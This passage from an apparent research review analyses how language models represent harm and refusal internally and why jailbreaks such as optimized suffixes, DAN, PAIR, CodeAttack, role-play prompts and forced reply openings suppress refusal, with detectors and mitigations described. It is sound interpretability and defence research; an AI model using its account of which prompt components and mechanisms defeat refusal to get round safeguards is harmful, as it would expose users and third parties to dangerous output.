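The yoga answer is hard to interpret. Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that came with a typical excuse. The removal test is ambiguous in the same way, because a model would stop refusing whether it had lost the ability to detect harm or only the ability to refuse in response. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they acknowledge that it may represent "harm" or "danger".

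They also examined one optimized suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests three times: plain, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was high for plain requests and stayed high with the random text. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, so adding gibberish alone doesn't explain the drop. They tested only one suffix on one model here, and they don't present the result as a full account of how suffixes work.

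### More than one refusal direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether refusal depends on only one direction. They searched for directions using optimization instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

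Removing a direction found by optimization had fewer side effects than removing the difference-in-means direction. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 51.4 when the optimized direction was removed, and to 47.8 when the difference-in-means direction was removed. Over seven models, removing the optimized direction lowered the score by about 40% less on average, so the difference-in-means direction probably represents something besides refusal.

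In every model they tested, they also found sets of up to five perpendicular directions b₁ … bₙ that they could mix:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

These mixtures form a cone. Directions sampled from it also controlled refusal, but less reliably as the cone's dimension increased, especially in smaller models.

Finding a cone of directions doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Removing one direction leaves the activation's component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but that component can change in later layers because they compute from the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference-in-means direction also became weaker in later layers. Removing the difference-in-means direction likewise weakened the perpendicular one.

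They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition. Removing any one of them made models comply more often than removing a random direction did, though each new direction worked less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose steadily as they removed more of these directions together, and with four removed it exceeded that of the difference in means.

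To check whether these directions were accidents of the network that no prompt affects, the group optimized suffixes to weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes worked 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Prompts can therefore affect that direction, but the test doesn't show that the jailbreaks people write do so. All the directions came from training toward the same example refusals and answers, which the researchers say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

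*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as declining a task the model can't do. Each kind had a different direction, though the safety-related directions were closer to one another. Steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Jailbreak vectors also differed in direction but had much the same effect on refusal.

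### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

Unlike the work above, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated refusal from harm. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that end the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused much less often without the template tokens after the request, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

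Models answer some harmful requests even without a jailbreak and refuse some harmless ones. These mistakes help researchers distinguish recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao and colleagues measured whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model refused or harmless requests it answered.

| Request | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the prompt |
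|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The model's internal states group by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model is about to refuse or comply at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighboring tokens and found that the last token of the request was the only position where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests grouped by harm in every model.

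They raise an objection to their own reading of the second column. A model might answer a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. The activation at the last token of the prompt would then be close to those for harmless requests, even if that token encoded only harm. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turn to steering.

Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, and called it the harmfulness direction. In their slides, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction on Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made models refuse, so the effect on ordinary requests doesn't distinguish the two.

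The researchers therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes a request as harmful should then answer with an agreeable word. The table shows the usual results.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
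| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction leads to a refusal in an ordinary chat but to "Certainly" here, so a general push toward positive or negative words can't explain both results. The most informative result for the refusal direction is in the bottom right cell, where adding it to a harmful request changes the answer to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should make "Certainly" even more likely.

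A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a refusing model would decline to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction is named for its function, and that it seems to produce the words of a refusal directly. They expected mixed results if the model were free to choose its wording. The direction may therefore encode how a negative reply begins more than a general decision to decline.

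### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal intact

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak: optimized suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some jailbreaks. Their conference slides imply that models recognize jailbreaks in general as harmful, but the written results support this only for some.

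The separation may also explain a disagreement about suffixes. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues later found that a suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction, and they note the contrast without resolving it. Both results can be right if a suffix blocks refusal without changing how the model represents harm, though the two groups worked with different models.

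Fine-tuning can also break the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed, even though the models now complied. Models may learn to recognize harm mostly in pretraining, and safety training may mainly teach them to refuse when they recognize it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured only the effect of this fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues leave open how much safety training adds to a model's ability to recognize harm.

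They also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. They suggest this might explain why training a model to accept unsafe requests on one subject can weaken its refusals on others. The training may change a refusal signal that all the subjects share.

### Latent Guard and a harder test of it

If a model still registers harm when a jailbreak succeeds, a detector could read that signal and step in. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard. For each layer, it compares the activation a at the last token of the request with two stored averages, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests:

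score = average over layers of [cos(a, μ_harmful) − cos(a, μ_harmless)]

Latent Guard flags a request when the score is zero or higher. Zhao and colleagues report that it flagged 75% of the persuasion attacks that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, flagged 17.8%. All of those prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it wasn't flagging everything.

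Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, gave the idea a harder test. They reworded harmful and harmless requests, added persuasion or wrapped them in text that resembled a jailbreak. They tried 38 ways of detecting harmful requests from the activations of 15 models. To compare a detector with a model's own refusals, they set its threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful ones it caught.

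In every model, the original version of Latent Guard ranked prompts by harm less accurately than a simple classifier based on which words and word pairs appear in the prompt. Detectors that read the last token of the request failed under persuasion and caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused. Detectors that read the end of the prompt did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But those detectors largely followed each model's decision to refuse. For some of the extra detections, the model had in fact hedged or refused in unusual words, and a phrase-matching program had counted the reply as an answer.

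The study still supports the separation itself. Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A measure of harm should give such a prompt a similar score in both models, while a measure of refusal should score it higher in the model that refused. Readings at the end of the request mostly behaved like the measure of harm, and readings at the end of the prompt behaved like the measure of refusal. (A tendency to refuse that all the models share would escape this test.)

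The harm signal therefore seems to be real but heavily dependent on wording, since probes that read it did about as well as classifiers that were trained on the same examples and saw only the text. A jailbreak can then weaken the signal by rewording a request without changing what the user wants. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that tracks the signal from layer to layer and reports an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 98.4 on jailbreaks, against 96.9 for dedicated guard models. This comparison doesn't show how much the detector adds to the model's own refusals.

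### Three attacks measured on both directions

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues measured three attacks along both the harmfulness and refusal directions. DAN gives the model a character to play, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code. They built each direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and measured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal in the template after it. The table covers successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, measured at layer 27 of 32. The last column uses a separate harmfulness direction built from the models' answers.

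| Attack | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | Active | High |
| CodeAttack | Near the level of harmless prompts | Low | Moderate |

DAN reduces refusal while the harm signal remains, as Zhao and colleagues' account would predict. CodeAttack prompts look almost harmless on both measures. PAIR is harder to explain, because its attacks succeeded even though the refusal direction was active, which should make the model refuse. The signal may be too weak to stop an answer, or refusal may also depend on other directions, which is consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' results. Elsewhere, *HARC* describes successful attacks in general as suppressing refusal before the answer, which doesn't fit its own result for PAIR.

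On Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate in later layers, so measurements in the middle of the network could miss the difference between them. The patterns for the three attacks hold across the layers where the directions separate.

The harmfulness signal rose again while the model wrote its answer, even for PAIR. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing what it is producing. A simpler explanation is that the answer itself contains undisguised harmful text, and a direction built from harmful and harmless answers will respond to that text. Chua and colleagues also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the rise look larger than an average would. The refusal signal was also high during DAN and PAIR answers, so a high refusal signal doesn't guarantee that a model will stop.

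The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are less clear. CodeAttack again looked harmless before the answer. For PAIR, one passage reports moderate to high readings on both directions, while another reports a negative harmfulness reading on both models. During the answer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 on Qwen, compared with 0.27 on Llama, so it is harder to tell on Qwen whether harm recognition or refusal has returned.

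The basic geometry also appeared in models from three other families, although harmfulness and refusal were more clearly separated before the answer in some models than in others. Chua and colleagues ran the attacks only on Llama and Qwen and left out optimized suffixes. The table includes only one attack per type, so it can't show that all role plays behave like DAN. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) studies role play alone, changing the context while keeping the request fixed.

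### Did the studies measure the same thing?

Ball and colleagues found that most successful jailbreaks weakened the model's internal signal of harmfulness, while Zhao and colleagues found that some left it strong. The two groups use "the last token of the instruction" to refer to different tokens. Ball and colleagues mean the template tag that marks the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues mean the last token the user wrote, and they place refusal in the template that follows.

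Ball and colleagues also built their vector at that tag, in nearly the same way that Arditi and colleagues built a refusal direction. So what Ball and colleagues called a drop in harmfulness was probably at least partly a drop in refusal. They recognized this possibility and repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drops became smaller on every model except MPT, as we would expect if refusal had contributed to them.

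This check doesn't show how much was refusal. Averaging over all tokens includes many that come before the model has processed the whole request, which could also weaken a true harmfulness vector. Building the vector at the last token of the request and measuring the jailbreaks there would be more direct.

*HARC* did measure harmfulness at that token, and PAIR and CodeAttack still lowered it. So some attacks do lower the harm signal, and the choice of where to measure can't fully explain the finding of Ball and colleagues. Their attacks included several role plays but neither of *HARC*'s other two types. If those role plays work like DAN, the harm signal would drop sharply at the tag even though it stayed high at the end of the request. Nobody has measured harmfulness at both positions for the same attacks on the same models.

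Jailbreaks also make it unclear which token counts as a request's last. When someone hides a harmful question among other writing tasks, the prompt may end with a question about candy. A low harm signal at the end of the prompt could mean that the model never detected the harmful question, or that the signal had faded by then. Measuring at the last token of the harmful question would distinguish these explanations.

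Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective at stopping other attacks, which seemed to suggest that the attacks share a cause, a loss of perceived harm. But if that component partly represents refusal, the attacks may have little in common beyond their outcome.

### How the patterns fit the two causes

If a jailbreak works through what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, the model should recognize the harm but answer anyway because an instruction outweighs its training to refuse. DAN fits this explanation, since harmfulness stays high and refusal falls. If the cause is mismatched generalization, an unfamiliar disguise should keep the model from recognizing the request as harmful, which fits CodeAttack. Together, these patterns count against the view that every jailbreak hides the harm from the model.

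But the DAN pattern could also come from mismatched generalization. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize harm in an unfamiliar prompt and still fail to refuse. Recognition and refusal could each fail to carry over to new prompts. If pretraining taught the model to recognize harm in a role play, but safety training included few role plays, harmfulness would stay high and refusal would be low without any conflict between objectives.

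Suffixes also seem to lower refusal and leave harmfulness mostly intact, but they contain no instruction, so competing objectives explain them poorly. This pattern therefore isn't enough to identify why a jailbreak works.

PAIR fits neither cause well. Peláez-González and colleagues classify it under competing objectives, but on Llama it lowered the harmfulness reading and left refusal active, the reverse of what would be expected from that cause. Chua and colleagues think its rewrites resemble educational questions. If so, some of the rewritten requests may be milder than the originals, and a low harmfulness reading would be partly correct.

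Testing the competing objectives explanation properly would also require measuring the drive that competes with refusal. Ball and colleagues first tried this with a helpfulness vector in Vicuna 13B. Helpfulness tended to be high when harmfulness and refusal were low, but they couldn't determine whether jailbreaks changed the balance. Comparing Wei and colleagues' rules against refusing with the inverted version would be a cleaner test. If competing objectives explain why only the original rules worked, both versions should leave harmfulness about equally high, and only the original should lower refusal.

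Another possible test is to restore the harm signal, which should bring back refusals if an attack works by weakening it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried this on two models with an attack that writes the opening of the model's reply. Adding the harmfulness direction restored refusal more often than adding a random vector of the same size, by 34 percentage points on one model and 17 on the other. The effect was partial, and it doesn't show that the attack had weakened the signal, because a stronger signal might also help a model refuse when it has already detected the harm but the opening of the reply is pushing it to continue.

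## Attention heads, features and tokens behind successful attacks

Steering can show that a refusal or harmfulness direction affects what a model does, but not which parts of the network weakened that direction during a jailbreak or which words in the prompt were responsible. To find out, researchers examine individual attention heads, features and tokens.

### Heads and sparse features

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has two modules. The attention module moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Information about the request can therefore reach the tokens at the end of the prompt only through attention.

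The attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token j, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving out some scaling, token i contributes

Yᵢ→ⱼ = Aⱼᵢ xᵢ W

to token j, where A is the weight, xᵢ is the activation of token i and W is a matrix that the head learned in training.

Sparse features split an activation into parts that may be easier to interpret. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes as a network that learns to compress and reconstruct activations while keeping most of its units inactive for any given input. It approximates an activation h as

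h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here b is a constant, the v's are thousands of fixed directions, and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. A transcoder similarly breaks the computation inside an MLP into features.

Researchers test heads and features by patching, which means recording a value in one run of the model and copying it into another. If copying a head's output from a plain request into a jailbreak makes the model refuse, that head affects the outcome.

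### Suffixes that crowd out the request

Optimized suffixes are the easiest attacks to study this way because the request and the attack occupy separate stretches of the prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with GCG, the standard search method, and paired them with 741 harmful requests. GCG optimized each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

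They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text after it. When they blocked it to the template tokens just before the reply, nearly every attack failed. To check whether the block worked only by preventing an agreeable first word, they repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

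The reverse test used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed, so changing the outputs at those few tokens is enough for many of these jailbreaks to work.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score:

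D = ⟨Y_part, Y_total⟩ / ‖Y_total‖²

Y_total is the attention module's output at the last template token, and Y_part is the contribution from one part of the prompt. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the suffix's score is 0.75 and the request's is 0.25. The scores for all the tokens add up to 1.

In one example, the request's influence began to fade at about layer 7 of 26, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Any added text would cause some of this, because an attention head that gives weight to new tokens has less left for the request. But the GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as random strings, formatting instructions and handwritten demands for cooperation.

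Across 350 suffixes, the more universal ones tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between universality and dominance at layer 20. The relationship remained when the researchers looked only at prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. Dominance still leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained.

The researchers based a mitigation on this measurement. While the model ran, they took the contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens and cut the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. On prompts where the attacks had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on tests of knowledge and helpfulness fell by at most 2.2 points. The suffixes came from ordinary GCG runs, so the test doesn't show how well the mitigation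 would work against an attacker who knew about it.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention also drifts away from the harmful request in several other kinds of jailbreak. This drift may well be common, but the handwritten demands for cooperation, which can also work as jailbreaks, weren't nearly as dominant as the GCG suffixes. The dominance score also measures only how much a suffix contributes, so two suffixes with the same score could write quite different information into the template tokens.

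### Role play and the safety relay

Role-play jailbreaks usually leave the harmful request undisguised. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied how role play changes the model's response to it. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into four role-play prompts. Without role play, the refusal rate for harmful requests was between 41% and 99%, depending on the model and the set of requests. With role play, it fell to at most about 10%, averaged over the four prompts.

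They compared the average activations for the harmful and harmless versions. If r is the difference between them without role play and δ is the difference with it, the score

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

is near 1 when role play leaves the contrast intact and near 0 when little of it remains in the original direction. The table gives the range across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B in late layers.

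| Effect of role play | Score at the request | Score just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | | 0.26–0.30 |

Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between recognizing harm and refusing the "safety relay", and they conclude that successful role play weakens it. The low score before the reply is more informative than the contrast at the request. The harmful and harmless versions of the request differ in the same words with or without role play, so much of that contrast would remain even if the model had stopped treating the request as harmful.

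They also divided each role play into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and answer format, and tested every combination of these parts. The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers, averaged over both sets of requests and all four role plays.

| Text around the request | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Persona | 17.7 |
| Scenario | 19.3 |
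| Closing instructions | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 |
| All three | 80.2 |

Adding the scenario raises the rate by 5.4 points when the request is bare and by 39.4 points when it has closing instructions. Each part's effect depends on which other parts are present. The persona has the smallest effect by itself, although most taxonomies would classify the prompt as role play because of it.

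The researchers then looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B responsible for these effects, using one of the four role plays without its persona. They ran each prompt with and without the scenario, and copied head outputs from the run without it into the run with it. Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 lowered harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points and raised refusals by 62.8. For the closing instructions, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 reduced harmful answers the most, by 33.3 points, compared with 29.5 for three heads in layer 12.

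Copying in the other direction did much less. When the researchers put outputs from the version with the scenario into the version without it, harmful answers rose by 20.5 points, and by only 1.2 points for the layer 12 heads. These heads can help restore refusal but cannot remove it alone.

The MLP in layer 10 might work by changing what the heads in layer 12 do. To check, the researchers replaced the MLP's output but held those heads at their original values. On 32 requests, the MLP's effect didn't change, so the test gave no evidence that it works through those heads. They also tried to find out what the layer 15 heads respond to. The heads seemed to distinguish carrying out an activity from analyzing it, but the results also changed with the wording of the analysis instructions.

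These experiments also don't show that the heads work through the contrast that weakens before the reply. Most of the test requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project. Only 14% of the harmless requests got useful answers even before anyone changed the heads, so they couldn't reveal side effects. A cruder intervention, which shifted activations by the scenario's average effect, raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

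*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes role play differently, as pushing a model away from its default persona. In one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, limiting that movement stopped the harmful answers, although the model still accepted the role. Losing the default persona could be one way to weaken the relay.

### LOCA and explanations of a single jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja use LOCA to explain individual jailbreaks by searching for a short list of changes that would make a successful jailbreak fail.

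It starts with a jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused. At a chosen layer, LOCA pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens when the lengths differ. For every token i and sparse feature direction v, it then estimates the effect of copying over the plain request's value along v:

estimated change in L = (∇L · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

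L measures how much the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply differ from those for the plain request. The first factor is how quickly L changes as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the copy would move the activation. LOCA makes the change that should reduce L most, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer were enough to restore the first word of the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, Qwen 3 8B ten and Gemma 2 2B twelve, in most cases at later layers. Two earlier methods usually failed to restore the word even after 20 changes. On Llama, most of the changes in early layers were at tokens in the user's message, while in middle layers a larger share were at template and punctuation tokens.

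In their case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that told Llama to act in "Developer Mode" and asked about acquiring illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening a feature associated with requests for code. The jailbreak may have worked partly by making its question resemble an ordinary programming request.

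At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five changes, mostly to features with no obvious connection to safety. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature.

One prompt can therefore have two explanations, depending on the layer. Two prompts from the same family can also differ for other reasons, such as the kind of harm requested or the position of the important words. There may also be many short lists of changes that would restore refusal, and LOCA finds only one, by choosing the best change at each step. If so, different lists wouldn't mean that the jailbreaks worked differently. Applying the changes found for one prompt to others in its family would help separate these possibilities.

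The lists are also harder to interpret because pairing the user's tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so it matters little which one LOCA copies from. If so, some changes may restore refusal simply by adding a signal of harm, as subtracting a jailbreak vector can.

LOCA also sometimes fails because it focuses on the first word of the reply. Some jailbreaks make the model begin with a refusal and then comply, and others make it begin with the same word as a refusal for another reason. In about 10% of the Llama jailbreaks, the reply began with the same word as the reply to the plain request, which leaves LOCA little to correct.

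### Safety features that stay silent

Looking for the most active features can fail to explain a jailbreak. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) removed highly active features that its analysis had linked to successful attacks, and the model's behavior didn't change. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, argue that the important feature may be one that should have activated but didn't.

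About 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt. Most are inactive because nothing in the prompt activates them, but others may be inactive because active features suppress them. Suppose a feature activates when its input exceeds 2. If the prompt raises the input by 5 and other features lower it by 4, the feature stays inactive, just as it would if the prompt raised the input by only 1. Its activation is zero in both cases, so a probe that uses only active features can't distinguish them.

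Swain and Dutta searched for such features in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They picked 50 candidates per model that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, then switched each off on refused requests where it had been active. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. Switching off the strongest candidate, in Gemma 3 4B, did so for 82.5% of the requests tried.

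They ranked the features by a score:

CAP = z_drive × z_suppression × criticality

Criticality is the share of refusals that disappear without the feature. The drive term compares the feature's input with the model's average, and the third term does the same for suppression by other features. Swain and Dutta intend a high score to mean that all three are large, but a feature can also score high when drive and suppression are both below average, because two negative values multiply to a positive number. One of Gemma 3 4B's higher-scoring features was below average on both. Drive is also measured after other features have reduced the input, so it doesn't isolate the prompt's contribution.

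The interventions are better evidence than the ranking. Swain and Dutta kept the prompt unchanged, multiplied the activity of a feature's suppressors, and compared the effect with that of amplifying random features from the same layers.

| Features amplified | Change in the safety feature's activation | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors, 2 times | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors, 4 times | −35% | 18% |
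| Suppressors, 8 times | −42% | 29% |
| Random features, 8 times | −6% | 5% |

One test of whether jailbreaks suppress features on their own used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model answered. On Qwen 3 8B, six of the ten features examined lost activation while suppression rose 1.9 to 3.3 times. Amplifying one feature's suppressors by about that much changed only 9% to 18% of refusals, so suppressing a single feature can't account for most successful jailbreaks.

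The drop in activation may also be partly an artifact. Swain and Dutta averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in the prompt, so a longer rewrite could lower the average even if the feature responded just as strongly to the request. Some rewrites may also have softened the request. One changed a demand for a fabricated news story into a request for an article about a fictional health scare.

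On Gemma 2 2B, restoring one inactive feature to its level on the plain request brought back refusal for only 27 of 182 jailbreak prompts (14.8%). Refusal may need several features at once, so removing one can break it, but restoring one isn't enough if others are still missing. An attack can also succeed without suppressing a feature that refusal needs. On Gemma 3 4B, the feature with the largest effect when switched off became 16% more active under PAIR.

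*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives some independent support. The 25 features most useful for steering Llama 3.1 8B away from jailbreaks were all weaker under a jailbreak. In LOCA's case study, strengthening a feature for harmful requests also helped restore refusal. Comparing a jailbreak with the plain version of its request can therefore reveal which features were weakened, but not what weakened them.

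### One pathway or separate failures?

The four accounts could describe one pathway, in which information about harm starts at the request, reaches the template tokens through attention, and activates features that lead to refusal. Suffixes reduce how much of the request gets through. Under role play, a contrast is present at the request but is much weaker just before the reply. The safety features Swain and Dutta found are mostly in late layers, where they might fail to activate because too little information reached them.

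*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found a similar split in two Llama models under several kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR. The attacks suppressed some heads in early layers, while heads in middle layers kept producing a strong signal. Silencing eight of the vulnerable heads raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to more than 95% on requests the models normally refused.

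Yin and colleagues call this a sufficient route to a jailbreak, though not necessarily the only one. They pooled the attacks when they classified the heads, so the result doesn't show that each kind of attack suppresses the same heads. They also describe the remaining signal as recognition of harm, but they measured it along a refusal direction, so it could instead be a tendency to refuse that is too weak to produce a refusal.

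Other evidence points to separate failures. In the role plays, the scenario and the closing instructions had their largest measured effects in different parts of Llama, so a single prompt may interfere with refusal in more than one place. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies attention heads that help jailbreaks succeed by promoting continuation, which pushes the model toward answering rather than removing a signal of harm.

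Attention can't fully explain why attacks succeed either, because they also work on a model without attention heads. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, which passes information between tokens by other means. Attacks that force the opening of the reply succeeded on it 98% of the time. A refusal direction taken from a transformer also affected Falcon-Mamba's refusals once it was mapped into that model's activations. Different architectures can apparently form similar representations of refusal through different mechanisms, and attacks may disrupt those mechanisms in different ways.

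The studies of suffixes, role play and LOCA all include Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could compare their accounts directly. They could make the same requests using suffixes and role plays, then see whether restoring the three heads in layer 15 stops both attacks. If it stopped only the role plays, the attacks would have little in common at that point in the network, even if both weaken refusal later.

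An explanation of a family of attacks also may not hold for every prompt in it. The role-play scores compare group averages, so they can't be calculated for a single prompt. Dominance can be, but the model may still refuse a prompt with a highly dominant suffix. When Swain and Dutta restored features one at a time, the most effective feature brought back refusal on 30% of prompts and the least effective on none. These accounts identify changes that make a harmful answer more likely across a family, but they don't explain why a particular prompt worked.

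*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes a causal handle from a complete bottleneck. Intervening on a handle changes the behavior. If the component is a complete bottleneck, no other permitted change to the activations can restore the old behavior while the intervention stays in place. The role-play heads and the suppressed features are handles, but none of these experiments shows that every successful prompt in a family depends on them.

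## Why a reply that has begun is seldom broken off

Many of the experiments on heads and features look at the start of the reply, because the first words usually show whether the model will refuse. Those words also influence what follows, which is why forced openings can work.

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

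P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, so that the model almost never gives the harmful answer. But if an attack gets the first few tokens written, the chance that the model completes the answer depends only on the later factors, which training may have left unchanged.

Suppose models A and B each start to comply with 2% of harmful requests. Once model A starts, it has a 2% chance of stopping at each of 20 sentence breaks, so it stops in about 33% of cases (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). Model B has a 10% chance at each break, so it stops in about 88% of cases. The table shows how often each would finish a harmful answer.

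| Model | Plain requests | Requests with a forced compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3% | 67% |
| B | 0.2% | 12% |

With plain requests, a tester would need about a thousand per model to tell the two apart reliably. With forced openings, a few dozen would do. Stopping late may not help much either, because the harmful part may already be written. Model A stops within the first five breaks only 10% of the time, and model B 41%. (Real models don't have a fixed chance of stopping, so this is only a sketch.)

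### Measuring safety training by position

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training tends to produce what they call shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of a reply.

They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had only been through pretraining. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in the answer, they gave both versions the request and the answer so far, then calculated how much the predictions for the next token differed:

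D = Σᵥ π_chat(v) log( π_chat(v) / π_base(v) )

This is the KL divergence, summed over every possible next token v. If the models could only refuse or continue, D would be about 2.2 when the chat model refused 98% of the time and the base model 10%, and about 0.001 when those rates were 5% and 4%.

The chat models' predictions diverged from those of a model without safety training much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. Well into the answer, the predictions were roughly the same.

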